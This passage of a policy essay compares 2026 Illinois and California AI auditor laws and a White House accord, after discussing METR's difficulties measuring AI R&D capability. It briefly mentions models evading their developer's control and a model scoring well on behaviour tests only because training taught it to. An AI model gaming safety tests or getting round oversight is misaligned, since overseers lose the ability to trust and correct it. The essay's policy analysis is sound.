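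Faster audits will not help if nobody knows how to measure the capability being audited. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' AI R&D capabilities were also getting harder to measure. METR has traditionally given models tasks that people have also done, and rated each task's difficulty by how long the people took. Its newer tests include more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), in one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for the Anthropic study because choosing what to research next is closer to the open-ended tasks than to the ones behind the estimate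 of 1.9. The results also depend on staff judgement, which is slower to collect than an automatic score and harder for an outsider to check.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that people should be talking about "auditing" and "verifying" yet. Companies rarely make claims about loss of control over AI that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled ways to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on a test of its behaviour only because training taught it to do well on such tests. She therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that researchers can work out what the standards should be. Brundage and colleagues agree that audits need meaningful standards, but expect much of the evidence to stay confidential and would rely more on expert auditors to interpret it.

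Cotra's objection is convincing for loss of control. It applies less to research speed, where Anthropic had committed to an acceleration threshold of 2, a number METR could try to check. Even so, METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

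## Auditor rules of 2026: Illinois, California and the White House accord

METR could examine Anthropic only because the company agreed to it, since no American law required an AI developer to admit an outside auditor. In 2026 two states and the White House began to change this. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year. California will register auditors and approve some as experts, but does not require anyone to hire one. The White House persuaded six companies to promise to hire auditors. None of the state audit rules applies yet, so they can be judged only by their wording.

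### Illinois: an audit every year

The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* places its audit duty on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Act covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property.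 The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

The auditor checks whether the developer has met its duties under one section of the Act:

- write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risk
- publish a report on each new model, with a summary of its risk assessments
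- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models used inside the company
- make no materially false or misleading statement about these risks or the framework

The duties to report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the required audit does not cover them.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add safeguards to any model that raises novices' success rate on a weapons-related test by 20 percentage points. Its newest model raises the rate by 25 points, and the company releases it without the safeguards. The auditor would have to report and explain this. If the company had set its threshold at 30 points, the same release would have complied, because the Act requires developers to define thresholds but does not set any. SMACTR had the same weakness, since its audits also measured companies against their own principles.

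### Choosing the Illinois auditor

The developer picks the auditor and may pay it, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest". This could matter for a group like METR, which charges no fee but uses companies' models for free. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety. No public body has to approve the auditor, and the Act does not require developers to change auditors periodically.

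From 2028, an Illinois auditor will be entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act. METR's criticism of Anthropic's August risk report depended on seeing the private version, which Anthropic chose to share. The developer may insist that the auditor read such documents on the developer's premises and take no copies. The Act does not make clear whether "materials" include the model itself, so a developer could argue that the auditor may read its test results but not repeat the tests.

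The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the managers responsible have enough power. It must also describe the audit's methods and disclose any conflicts of interest the auditor has. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

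The developer may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General also receive the redacted copy, and if they ask to see the report, the developer may still redact it. This is a serious weakness, because the officials who enforce the law may know little more than the public. The Act does exempt any unredacted reports that officials hold from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through a lawsuit.

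### Penalties and dates in Illinois

A company violates the Act if it breaks its own framework or makes a misleading statement, so if an auditor reported either, the Attorney General would have grounds to sue. No one else can sue under the Act. A bad audit report is not in itself a violation, and it does not stop a company from releasing a model. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, whereas the EU's AI Act allows fines of 3% for most breaches.

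The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must begin filing statements about their ownership and contacts and helping to pay for the law's administration. The framework and audit requirements begin on 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days before its audit requirement begins.

### California: auditors that nobody has to hire

California's governor signed two bills on 9 September 2026. The first, whose final text is reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set rules for how auditors apply to become "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) and how IVOs are suspended. It sets no deadline for approving the first IVO.

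Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests and methods they propose. The agency must consider whether they have expert staff, manage conflicts of interest and are not controlled by the companies they assess. As in Illinois, the assessed company may pay, but the payment may not depend on the result. The agency must also plan for suspending IVOs, for reasons such as misrepresentations, conflicts or security lapses. It must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

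The law does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that earlier versions were more ambitious. Under one, courts would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its system, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the enacted law, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This change is better for injured people but gives companies less reason to volunteer for an audit. Another version would have created a state commission to develop standards for assessing AI systems, but the agency will instead look for existing ones.

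The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

| | Registration (AB 1405) | Approval as an IVO (SB 813) |
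|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Anyone who sells or carries out covered audits from 2029 | Nobody |
| What the auditor submits | Contact details, certifications, services, audit procedures and a fee | Qualifications, proposed tests and methods, evidence for both |
| Does the state judge competence first? | No | Yes |
| How the auditor can lose it | Removal for breaking the rules, after a chance to correct the problem | Suspension or termination, under procedures due by 2028 |

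Registration is therefore weaker than a licence, which normally requires applicants to prove their competence. It also should not exclude studies like *Gender Shades*, which probably would not count as a covered audit because it did not examine any company's controls.

AB 1405's main rules on conflicts of interest are stricter than Illinois's:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business or other relationship likely to impair its independence, apart from a reasonable fee.
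- It may not audit its own work, such as a control that it designed for the client.
- Nobody may seek a job with the audited company while working on the audit.
- Nobody may work on the audit who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months.

An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version dropped this restriction, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply to the company days later. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues wanted waiting periods for people moving from auditor to company or from company to auditor.

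Licensed accountants count as meeting these rules if they follow their own profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This should make it easier for accounting firms to enter the market.

The auditor gives its report to the audited company, which does not have to publish it. The report must disclose any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. Such disclosures would have helped readers of New York's hiring audits. Anyone can report misconduct by an auditor, and the agency may investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

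Virginia may go further, since its legislature has ordered a study of how to license AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI) signed a voluntary accord on the safety of frontier AI. Journalists have used several names for it, as in the titles *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) and *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala). It is also the "constitution" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

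The companies made four commitments: to have technical safety controls, an internal team to monitor safety, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The accord gave no dates. On 3 December the White House published some, after the companies met its AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

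| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce which technical safety controls it plans, and when |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The companies therefore had 28 days from the announcement to choose an auditor, and the hiring deadline falls a month before the standards the auditor might check are due. This timing could be useful if the auditor comments on the drafts, but under California's conflict rules an auditor that designed a company's controls could not then audit them. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The last item is only an aim, so a company could miss it without breaking a commitment.

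All these promises are voluntary. Basu summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This is harsh, since using an outside auditor is more than self-policing, but the company chooses that auditor and faces no legal penalty for ignoring the findings.

According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering giving the accord legal force. That could affect Illinois, whose law lets developers comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state recognises as equivalent. To qualify, the federal document must require independent audits and incident reports at least roughly as strict as Illinois's. A voluntary accord does not appear to meet that condition, but a binding version might. Breaking the recognised federal rules would then also violate the Illinois Act.

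### The three approaches compared

| | Illinois | California | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets audited | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Whoever wants an audit, unless another law requires one | The six signatories, by promise |
| Who appoints the auditor | The developer | The party that wants the audit | The company |
| Who pays | The developer | Usually the audited party | Presumably the company |
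| Who licenses the auditor | Nobody | The state registers auditors from 2029 and may approve some as IVOs | No licensing body announced |
| Who disciplines the auditor | The Act gives nobody this job | The Government Operations Agency, or the accountancy board for accountants | No disciplinary body announced |
| Who reads the report | The developer in full; the state and the public with redactions | The audited party | The board committee |
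| What follows a bad report | A possible lawsuit and penalty if it reveals a violation | No automatic consequence | No legal penalty |

Illinois requires audits but has no system for approving auditors. California will have one, although it does not require audits. Combining the two would be an obvious improvement, but the first Illinois audits are due on the day California must finish its rules for approving auditors, a year before its register must open. The first auditors in Illinois will therefore probably have no state approval.

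### No settled profession or standard

The California Chamber of Commerce, whose members could face these audits, opposed AB 1405. Citizen Portal reports that the Chamber's representative, Laura Bennett, called an earlier version "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards and a way to judge auditors' quality. She warned that a register without clear standards would encourage poor audits and "breed distrust". The industry association TechCA also opposed the 2025 version, according to the California State Senate.

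Bennett had a good point. The final law requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Illinois's auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase that in finance refers to a detailed set of professional rules. Frontier AI has no comparable set. The Transparency Coalition regards NIST's 2023 framework as the only generally recognised one for managing AI risk, but it is voluntary. The AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues describe how much an auditor has verified, not what a safe company must do.

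The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that tests often fail to measure what assessors want them to, and that there is little agreement on the main risks. Illinois avoids some of this difficulty because its audits mainly check whether a company did what it promised. An auditor can often determine that from records and interviews, without settling how dangerous the model is. This makes the audit feasible by 2028, but it also means a company can pass with a weak framework.

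Supporters reply by comparing these audits to financial ones. Rob Ellerveld, who runs the Transparency Coalition, told California legislators that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements". His group campaigns for AI legislation and advised on the Illinois bill, so it is partly defending its own work. It argues that auditors have their reputation at stake, citing the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had approved Enron's accounts. But that risk did not stop Andersen from approving them. Illinois has no equivalent of the supervisory board that Congress created after the Enron scandal.

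A better argument for the laws is that the profession may not develop until somebody has to hire auditors. New York's hiring law created a small market by requiring audits, although these were often poor. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic and investment organisation, supported California's two bills as complementary parts of a "thoughtful and durable framework". Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told MLex (2026) that they were a first step towards rules requiring audits, and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Later laws requiring audits could use the auditors that California approves, but without such laws companies will not have to hire them.

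### How the rules could fail

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most consequential ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect companies more than the public. The new rules should avoid all three failures.

Illinois does fairly well on the first. The framework it requires must cover models used inside the company as well as released ones, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. A law that covered only released models would have missed much of what METR examined at Anthropic. However, the auditor checks only whether the developer has dealt with these risks as the Act requires, and does not have to look for others.

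The Illinois law is weaker on everyday harms. A lending model that wrongly refused 100,000 people would fall outside its definition of catastrophic risk, because there would be no single incident of a listed kind. Robodebt would have fallen outside it too. California defines a covered audit more broadly, to include controls needed to comply with any state law, which could include laws against discrimination. The woman refused a loan could benefit from such an audit, but only if the bank or its vendor chose to have one, or another law required it.

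California strengthened its law's protection of the public by dropping the presumption in favour of certified developers. With the presumption, a company could have made itself harder to sue by hiring a lenient certifier. Illinois requires companies to publish at least part of every report and penalises those that publish nothing. But a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could easily pay a $1 million penalty to avoid the greater embarrassment of publishing. Some employers in New York made a similar choice on a smaller scale when they paid for audits but did not post them.
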